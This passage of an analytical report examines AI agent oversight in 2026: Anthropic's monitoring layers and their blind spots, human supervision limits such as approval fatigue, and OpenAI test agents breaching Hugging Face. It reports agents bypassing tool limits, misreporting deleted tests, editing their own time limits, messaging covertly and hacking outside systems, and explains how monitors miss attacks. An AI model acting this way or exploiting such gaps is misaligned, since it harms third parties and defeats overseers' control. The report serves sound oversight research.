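McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

METR's public findings cover how fast research is moving but not how well people supervise it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring supervision directly. It defines the oversight gap as the amount of oversight that AI research needs minus the amount that people achieve. It also distinguishes the oversight people achieve from the oversight they have the capacity to provide, because a company may have enough reviewers and tools and still skip reviews to save money or time.

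Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. Agents can also take over routine work and free researchers to supervise, although a company may prefer to use that time to build more capable models. But agents also produce more work to review, and researchers may lose the skills needed to review it. Faster progress also makes each decision more important, because the next model may be a bigger jump than the last.

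Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, of which these six are the most relevant to supervision:

| Measure | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage that its oversight systems catch in a realistic trial | Doesn't reveal how often agents would try sabotage unprompted |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run, and how closely people check it | Relies on staff surveys |
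| Researchers' time | Hours spent on oversight and on other work | Staff privacy |
| Retrospective checks | Share of AI-generated work with defects, at each level of oversight | Requires a system for tracking the work |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research or hide misbehaviour | Requires a clear definition and reliable detection |
| Permission lists | Actions that agents may take with and without human approval | Teams must keep the list up to date |

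The retrospective checks require the most effort, but they come closest to measuring the gap itself. Suppose agents make 1,000 code changes in January, reviewers spend ten minutes on each, and a later audit finds defects in 2% of the changes they approved. By June the agents make 4,000 changes. Total review time is unchanged, so each change gets two and a half minutes, and the defect rate rises to 3%. The number of defects that reviewers missed has risen from 20 to 120. An automation index would show that agents were doing more of the work, but not that more defects were getting past review.

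A company should use several of these measures together, because each can mislead by itself. If people spend fewer hours on review, better tools may have made review faster, or people may have stopped reading. The second explanation is more likely if defects rise over the same period. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if defects rose while AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some measures, including subversion incidents and AI's part in these decisions, so that companies can report them without publishing commercial secrets.

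METR's list of the data it saw includes some of the other measures, such as staff numbers and surveys of productivity. It doesn't include hours spent on review or defects that reviewers missed. Anthropic has published some figures on supervision, but they mostly describe how its automated monitors check agents.

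## How Anthropic monitors about 30,000 agents

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes the company's figures on supervision along with its research automation index. Automated monitors do nearly all the checking, and people look at about 50 cases a week. The figures show that the checks cover a very large amount of work and rarely interrupt it, but they don't show how much harmful behaviour the checks miss.

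### One action, from proposal to review

An online monitor screens every action on Anthropic's main internal platform before it runs. For example, when an agent cleaning up after an experiment proposes a command that would delete a folder, the monitor blocks the command if it classifies the deletion as too dangerous.

The security blog mbgsec (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a check of this kind in Claude Code. A model first gives a one-token answer, to block or to allow, and most actions pass at this point. The model reasons step by step before making a final decision only if the first answer is to block, which keeps the cost down. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or what its tools return. This presumably makes it harder for the agent, or for hostile text on a web page, to get the monitor to approve something. However, the monitor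 would see the command to delete the folder but not the listing of its contents. The monitor on the internal platform may work differently.

If the monitor allows the deletion, the command becomes part of the agent's transcript, the record of everything it did on the task. An offline system reviews transcripts later. By then it is too late to save the folder, but the system can check whether the agent had a reason to delete it and whether the agent told the researcher. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, further automated filters then sort the flagged transcripts and can discard some of them. The remaining transcripts go to a person.

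Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives volumes for each stage:

| Stage | Volume | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| At work on the most-used internal platform | About 30,000 at a time | Agents |
| Analysed in August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Decisions |
| Blocked by the online monitor | 1 in 47,000, or about 21,000 in August by arithmetic | Decisions |
| Flagged by the offline system | 1 to 2 per 1,000 | Transcripts |
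| Escalated to people | About 50 a week | High-priority cases |

A billion decisions in a month, spread evenly over 30,000 agents, is one decision per agent every 80 seconds. An agent running continuously would be blocked about once every six weeks.

The share of flagged transcripts that reach a person depends on how long the transcripts are. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week. If a transcript contains 100 decisions on average, the offline system reviews about 2.3 million transcripts a week and flags between 2,300 and 4,500, so 50 cases would be 1 or 2% of the flags. If it contains only five, the system flags 45,000 to 90,000 a week, and 50 cases would be about 0.1%. At 100,000 flags a week, they would be 0.05%. These transcript lengths are assumptions, and one case may involve several transcripts, but at either length software dismisses nearly all the flags. A mistake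 in the later filters can therefore hide a serious case as completely as a mistake by the first monitor.

### What each layer can catch

The online monitor is best at catching a single action that is dangerous in itself, such as deleting the only copy of some data or sending a password to an outside address. Other actions look harmless without the context of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Opening a short link is ordinary, so the monitor can flag it as suspicious only if it has a record of the tool rejecting the full address. In other cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or exploited a basic software flaw to run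 commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

A review of the whole transcript can also catch behaviour that builds up slowly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives the example of an agent that was updating a set of software tests. It deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests. Programmers sometimes have good reasons to delete tests, and progress reports are routine, so a monitor would have to compare the deletion with the report to notice that the report was misleading.

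Patterns across several agents are harder to find, because every transcript may look normal. One agent might save a password in a shared file, a second might use it to open a database, and a third might copy the contents elsewhere. Anthropic has seen attackers work this way. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided tasks among several agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. To detect this, a monitor has to link records from different agents and times. The flag rate in the table is based on single transcripts, so it gives little evidence of whether Anthropic's internal system can do that.

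### Coverage is not detection

Anthropic's monitoring coverage, the share of its agents' activity that a monitor checks, was 100% in August, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the measurements. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) distinguish three claims that a developer might make: that monitors run wherever agents do, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they deserve trust. Anthropic's coverage figure is evidence for only the first claim, because a monitor that approved everything would also have 100% coverage.

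Even that evidence depends on which activity is counted. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's August risk report, that the company's offline system reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. At that rate, an incident would have to appear in about 350 transcripts before the system was more likely than not to sample even one of them. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The 100% figure could easily give the impression that Anthropic was watching everything if cited alone, because it covers only the check before each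 action on the main platform, while the 0.2% covers later review of other traffic, as of mid-July.

A monitor can also stop working without anybody noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, programs meant to recognise dangerous biological requests, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off both the classifiers and the logs of what they found, so the absence of alerts in that period was no evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff who read the 62 most worrying found no misuse that would have helped an attacker.

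### What a low block rate can mean

Let *h* be the share of decisions that are harmful, *d* the monitor's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of decisions it blocks is then

b = hd + (1 − h)f

Anthropic has published *b*, which is about 0.002%. Many combinations of the other three quantities give the same result. These examples are invented, and each has a billion decisions and 21,000 blocks:

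| Situation | Harmful decisions | Harmful and blocked | Harmless but blocked | Harmful and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved agents, good monitor | 20,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Badly behaved agents, weak monitor | 1,000,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 | 981,000 |
| No harmful decisions at all | 0 | 0 | 21,000 | 0 |

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that individual agents rarely misbehave. That may well be true, but the block rate isn't enough to establish it. The monitor's false alarm rate is at most about 0.002%, which is what it would be if every blocked decision were harmless. A rate this low explains how 30,000 agents can work under the monitor without constant interruption, but it may also mean that the monitor acts only in blatant cases.

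Outside data give some reason for doubt. Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misreporting of success in a similar share. Anthropic's offline system flags only 0.1 to 0.2% of transcripts. If Anthropic's agents misreported success as often as those in Zhang's study, and a transcript were equivalent to a session, the system could be flagging at most a tenth of those cases. The comparison is rough because the models and the work were different, and Anthropic may have set its monitors to look for more serious behaviour than a false claim about a test.

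### What is known about detection

Developers test offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harmful actions a badly behaved agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but, as GovAI points out, not how often they get through the later filters to a person. The second rate could be much lower. For example, if the first monitor flags 90% of attacks, the next filter keeps 80% of those, and the final ranking puts half of what's left among the week's high-priority cases, people will see 36% of the attacks. The ranking matters even more if 50 cases a week is the most reviewers can handle, rather than the number of serious cases that turn up.

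An automated check for Claude Code caught 89% of dangerous commands in an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, according to *approval is not oversight*, an article by the software vendor Unless. If the internal monitor did equally well, and every block in August was correct, it would have missed about 2,600 harmful decisions that month. But there is no evidence that it did, and the internal agents have different tasks and access.

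METR has examined parts of the internal system. Diario TI reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing it in March 2026. He found a simple way to make monitoring much less likely, a bug that left calls to sub-agents unreviewed, and monitors that very basic manipulation could fool. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Diario TI, they judged the risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. They also noted areas of reduced coverage, easy ways to turn monitoring off, and slow human review. If limited ability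 is the main protection, overall protection will weaken as models improve unless the monitoring improves too.

Shared blind spots are a risk here too, since developers often build monitors from their own models. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they will miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same ones. Anthropic's offline monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. A weaker model may be easier to trust, but it is also more likely to miss a subtle trick.

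### Figures that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of planted attacks that monitoring brings to a person's attention, with separate results for attacks that take a single action, build up slowly or form a pattern across agents. If a monitor catches all 300 planted attacks in a test, one can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested its own monitor on 6,122 labelled actions from its developers' sessions, but the worst cases, such as agents reading secrets or touching live data, were so rare in normal use that Cursor had to invent examples.

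Anthropic could estimate how many incidents it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 3,000 and find no harm, the rate of harmful transcripts is probably below 1 in 1,000. With 2.3 million transcripts a week, there could still be about 2,300 harmful ones, so random reading works better for common problems than for rare ones.

Anthropic's three measures of oversight are coverage, the escalation rate and review delay. PyTorchKR's table of the published results has values for coverage, blocks and human review, but none for delay. Delay can matter a great deal. Diario TI reports that, outside the most advanced training runs, OpenAI's alerts to staff work only in office hours. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, an agent working at the average pace on Anthropic's platform will have made about 2,800 more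 decisions.

Someone outside the company also has to check the numbers. According to PyTorchKR's summary, checking the oversight figures would require a published detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent teams that try to defeat the monitors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk staff and to let them track these measures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator will be Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that firms in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Accenture could still use its access to expose a bad detection rate, but a good rate would be more credible coming from an evaluator with less to lose.

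### Monitoring in ordinary companies

Anthropic runs its own models on its own platform, so it can see everything its agents do there. To explain why most companies can't yet monitor agents well, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses agents to open customer accounts and may have to collect records from several suppliers.

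**Storing records.** Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool use is impractically expensive. The cost depends largely on how a company stores the records. If 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and each action adds 20 kilobytes, 30 days of records take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. If the company instead stores each agent's full context at every step, at perhaps 400 kilobytes each time, the total is 12 terabytes, which also costs more to search.

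Privacy can be a bigger obstacle to keeping records than disk space. Anthropic keeps records from its most capable models for 30 days because, it says, the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that this policy stopped some regulated companies from using the models, since they would have had to notify customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic now lets such companies keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still looks for signs of misuse, but the companies pay for the storage and their staff have to deal with the alerts.

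**Running the monitors.** A monitor that is a large model needs computing power for everything it reads. Anthropic's classifiers for harmful model outputs originally added 23% to the computing power needed to run a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and analyzing only the small share that looked risky in more depth. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor with a similar design. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions, a cheap model reads the rest, and about 6% of all actions go to a stronger model. If the strong model costs 20 times as much per action as the cheap one, and the rules cost almost nothing, this design costs about 8% as much as having the strong model read everything. These shares come from Apollo's own traffic. By default, the rules also approve any action that only reads data, so a model might never review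 an agent's search through confidential files unless the company added a stricter rule.

**Too many alerts.** Suppose the same 1,000 agents make a million decisions a day. At Anthropic's block rate, staff would have about 21 blocks a day to review. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would have 1,000 false alerts a day, which would take 83 hours to review at five minutes each. Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among security staff, and note that many alerts are false and that analysts routinely miss important ones. Alerts about agents may also take longer to judge. If a monitor flags the rejection of a bank customer, the reviewer has to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

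Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor most heavily where a failure would do the most harm, so an agent checking loan applications would get much closer attention than one summarising meetings. This is sensible, and probably unavoidable on an ordinary budget, but it requires the company to know in advance which agents are dangerous. Anthropic's break-ins happened in traffic it had chosen to sample lightly.

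## How people supervise agents in a laboratory, in software teams and at Anthropic

Automated monitors mostly check for dangerous behaviour, so they are less likely to detect that an analysis used the wrong average or that a new program does something nobody wanted. The people who gave the agents the work usually have to find such mistakes. Researchers have studied how they do this in a biology laboratory, among software developers, and at Anthropic.

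### A computational biology laboratory

At the laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a graph. They give the same task to several systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and examine the outputs and logs. Conditions for oversight are unusually good there because the team defines each task in advance and its job is to find mistakes.

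Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge means understanding what an agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its steps, and control means being able to limit or direct them. Intervention means stopping, correcting or undoing the agent's work in time. It depends on the other three, because someone who can't tell that an agent is going wrong won't know when to pause it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers had concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a readable account of what an agent has done.

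**Auditing.** In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare their speeds with a small light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed first, then averages across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. But when the team examined the agent's method, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

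Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres a second. The average is 5. An agent that looked only at the third fly would also report 5, but it would have reported 1 if it had picked the first. Even a correct average doesn't show how much the flies' reactions varied, which the laboratory needs to know before it can say how certain the effect is.

Finding such an error means reading the agent's records, which can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain its own work is quicker but unreliable, because these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways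 that are hard to detect.

**Monitoring.** In another task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). Ryo first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, he can see that something has gone wrong before the agent builds on the data.

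The same plot can fail to show a subtler error. The agent calculates the leg's speed, smooths out the noise, and labels the leg as moving whenever its speed is above 20 millimetres a second. These labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent has to align them with a separate record of when the fly walked. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. A dedicated test could catch the shift, but someone would have to think of writing it.

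Passi and Singh use **steering** to mean the work people do before an agent starts, such as limiting its access to files, setting a budget, or breaking a large task into small steps. Limits are only useful if the agent can't change them. When the software company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist in 2024, some experiments exceeded the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Steering also requires people to anticipate mistakes. A rule to average each fly separately might have prevented the error in the fly experiment, but people often learn which rules they need from earlier failures.

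These cases show in detail how people miss errors, but not how often. Errors may be easier to miss in research where nobody knows the answer beforehand, because there is no expected result to compare an agent's output with.

### Software developers and code review

Software developers have more experience supervising agents in real work than most people do. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

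Of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, 12 used agents every day and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. They aimed for efficient oversight, not perfect oversight. They trusted code that passed its tests, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that they also treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. This saves a lot of reading. But if the fruit-fly agent had presented a plan to average every fly's speed, approving the plan would not have revealed that the agent used only one fly's speed.

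Developers take shortcuts partly because agents write code faster than people can review it. A working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, covers more than 500,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools were associated with a cumulative 240% increase in commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. The number of projects rose by 80% and published releases by only 30%, so there were about 2.6 times as many commits per release as before. The study was not a randomised experiment and doesn't show that slow review caused this increase. Developers may be saving their work in smaller pieces, or starting projects that they never release.

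There is more direct evidence from Anthropic, which acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that human review had become the constraint on its code. Commits per engineer at Anthropic rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Financial Express article *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If each commit took as long to review as before, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would now need about five.

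The software developer Armin Ronacher describes two responses. One is to accept less work. The open-source project Pi, for example, automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. The other is to have machines review the code first, so that people see only what has passed. People then have less to review, but the remaining errors are those the machines missed, which are probably harder for people to find too.

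### Anthropic's study of its workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when agents spread through a whole company. The researchers combined employment records and data on AI use with surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees. They acknowledge that a laboratory that develops and adopts its own models doesn't represent most companies.

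By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by the people using them. Financial Express gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for Anthropic's research organisations. According to Diario TI, the study assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of all agents and sub-agents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten sub-agents that each run for an hour therefore count as ten hours, even if a person could have done the same job in one. The ratio is a better guide to how much activity people have to supervise than to how much the agents achieve.

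Even non-technical employees would need half of a 40-hour week to read everything their agents produce. Those 20 hours are enough to read about 288,000 words at 240 words a minute. Checking the text against its sources takes longer. If it tripled the time, it would take 60 hours, so employees have to decide what to leave unread.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, building tools to track them, coordinating several at once, and reviewing their results. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are shares of sessions, not of working time. The increase also doesn't establish that agents are getting more scrutiny, because writing instructions for more agents could raise the figure without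 any additional review.

One employee described the experience as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People also still have to coordinate with each other. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown, and even technical staff without management duties spent 16% more.

The study almost certainly found that agents spend 80% of the time in interactive Claude sessions waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives the figure as a share of elapsed session time, and Diario TI and TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* both give it as a share of time in interactive sessions. The summary line of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article instead attributes 80% of the delays to agents waiting for people, which would be a very different finding. If delays took up 10%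 of a session and people caused 80% of them, agents would wait for people only 8% of the time.

The share of elapsed time that agents spend waiting can still exaggerate how much supervision slows them down, because it may include time when the user was away. Suppose an agent works for two hours of a ten-hour session and waits for the other eight, or 80% of the time. If the user was at lunch or in meetings for six of those eight hours, the agent waited for only two of the four hours when she was available, or 50%. The 30-minute rule removes long waits from the count of agent hours, but it isn't clear that the study also applied it to the 80%. Human attention could still be the bottleneck at 50%, though a less severe one.

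Wilmers and colleagues also looked for signs that faster work was of lower quality. They compared agents' code with people's code on several measures of whether somebody later corrected or deleted it, and found no difference. This is mildly reassuring, although they acknowledge that these measures don't capture every aspect of quality. Thin review could make the figures look better, because people only correct faults they notice.

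### How many agents one person can handle

Researchers who studied people controlling several robots developed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many machines one person can keep usefully busy. Danjou, in *the human is the new bottleneck*, applies the same idea to AI agents. If *N* is the neglect time, meaning how long an agent can work usefully without attention, and *I* is the interaction time, meaning how much attention it then needs before it can continue, fan-out is

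F = N/I + 1

Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. In those 30 minutes, its supervisor can spend five minutes with each of six other agents, so she can handle 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents in total.

This is a best case, because it assumes that the agents need her at evenly spaced times. In practice, one agent might stop after ten minutes and another after an hour, and one question might take a minute to answer and another twenty. Sometimes several agents will need her at once, and sometimes none will. In a standard queueing model where the agents' working times and her answering times vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions, an agent that stops waits about eight minutes on average for her attention. She is idle for nearly a fifth of the time, yet the seven agents do only as much work as 5.7 agents would without queues.

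Switching between agents lowers the number further. Osmani writes in *Your parallel Agent limit* that someone with four agents has to keep four problems in mind and judge separately how far to trust each agent. If it takes five minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each visit takes ten minutes instead of five, and fan-out drops from seven to four even before any queue forms.

| Situation | Minutes of unattended work | Minutes of attention | Agents |
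|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| The supervisor needs five more minutes to recall the task | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| The agent works twice as long and needs no more review | 60 | 5 | 13 |
| The agent works twice as long and needs twice the review | 60 | 10 | 7 |
| The supervisor only glances at the work | 30 | 2 | 16 |

Danjou recommends raising neglect time, for example by having agents ask one good question at the start, and lowering interaction time with summaries that a person can judge in ten seconds. Better agents would help raise neglect time, but longer unattended work usually leaves more to review, and if the review grows in proportion, one person can't handle any more agents than before. Short summaries are risky because they can omit important details. A summary of the fruit-fly analysis could have given the right number without mentioning the single fly. Under the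 formula, a two-minute glance also counts as a completed review, so a company that tried to maximise fan-out could easily end up with worse oversight.

In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani suggests letting work accumulate and reviewing several agents in one sitting. The reviewer switches between tasks less often, but an agent that stops for review sits idle longer, and one that continues may build more work on an early mistake. He also advises against running several complex tasks in parallel, such as diagnosing a strange bug and designing a system. Batching therefore suits routine work that a person can easily undo.

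In the original example, a supervisor who did nothing else would get six hours of agent work for each hour of her own, which matches Anthropic's ratio. But Anthropic's employees also do other work. If an employee spent half of a 40-hour week on her agents, she would have 20 hours to supervise 240 hours of agent work, or five minutes for each hour. Part of the 240 hours comes from sub-agents, and people may see only the combined result of their work.

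Data on a wider group of users suggest much lower numbers. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by Jellyfish Research, reports a software vendor's figures on how many agents people run at once. Even users who had at some point run many agents at once spent over 80% of their active time on a single agent. Those who had run at least four at once did so only 3.9% of the time. Jellyfish attributes this to limited attention, since a person who prompts agents interactively can direct only one at a time, and opening more windows mainly adds waiting. A person's peak number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many they can handle through an ordinary day.

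### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

The fan-out formula assumes that a supervisor's attention does not decline during the day. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. This is a position paper, so the measured effects it cites come from other studies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Studies cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. People also mistake fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy. A reviewer who first reads an agent's claim that a strange measurement is an instrument fault may look for evidence of a fault and never consider that the measurement might be real.

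Approval fatigue has a different cause, which is that careful checking rarely changes the result. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 actions a day and one in 200 is harmful. She will see a harmful action about once every two working weeks, and on most days she would get the same result by approving everything automatically. Staying careful is harder with a better agent. If only one action in 2,000 is harmful, she will see one about every 20 weeks. The evidence for fatigue among people who supervise agents comes mostly from their own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues quote a developer who called the work "stultifying". Such accounts show that the work is tedious, but not how many errors people miss because of it.

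The argument about lost skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An automated system does the routine work and leaves the difficult cases to a human operator, who gets less practice as the system improves. The operator is then least prepared when help is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This last result only weakly supports their argument, since brain activity while writing an essay doesn't measure how well someone can later find an error in an agent's work.

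The share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical employees fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. The study doesn't prove that AI caused this, but a company that hires few junior engineers may later have few experienced reviewers, because engineers learn to recognise bad code partly by writing code and having others correct it. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that some of its engineers and researchers worked less with their colleagues as they worked more with AI, which could also reduce what they learn from each other.

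Mitchell and colleagues' most worrying and least tested claim is that training on tired reviewers' approvals could make later reviews even less careful. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage close reading. Reviewers would then read even less carefully, and their approvals would become even less useful for training. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the whole loop as a possibility, not as an observed effect.

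One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Their distinction is sound, but experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often even as they approve fewer individual steps, which suggests they aren't simply becoming passive.

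### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies for both the software and the workplace. Several deliberately make approval slower. A reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the agent's, so that the agent's doesn't influence hers. Before an important decision, the software can also prompt her to state what evidence would change her mind. Others save attention for decisions that need it, by checking simple properties automatically and grouping related actions into one review.

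Like Reid and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. An organisation can also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. But tracking these signs is a form of workplace surveillance, a manager could use the data to judge performance, and a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave a page open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, because the reviewer doesn't know which errors were planted.

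Breaks, rotation and shifts address fatigue. Staff can protect their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval, and dropping targets that reward sheer output. Passi and Singh warn that users without the time, training and authority to act take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

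Most of these remedies take people's time. If recording an independent judgement adds two and a half minutes to each five-minute visit, the supervisor in the earlier example can handle five agents instead of seven. If she also spends one day a week working without AI, she has a fifth less time for supervision. Reviewers may also resist these remedies, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too heavily on AI.

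Managers would also have to accept slower work. In the workforce study, one Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Under that pressure, a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking work and finds nothing wrong appears less productive than one who approves the same work in two.

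## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took another week to find out that its agents were responsible. Its staff had already twice investigated misbehaviour by agents in the same test and had let the testing continue.

Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI described the break-in and its response in a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, covers what the agents did and why. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of what staff knew and when comes only from OpenAI.

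### What people saw, and when

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal server.

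| Date | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving each other messages on the server during training | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym, and they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
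| 8–10 July | Reached the internet, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI's account mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the test |
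| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The June alert was for port scanning, or checking a network for ways in. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to produce suspicious traffic, and the responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

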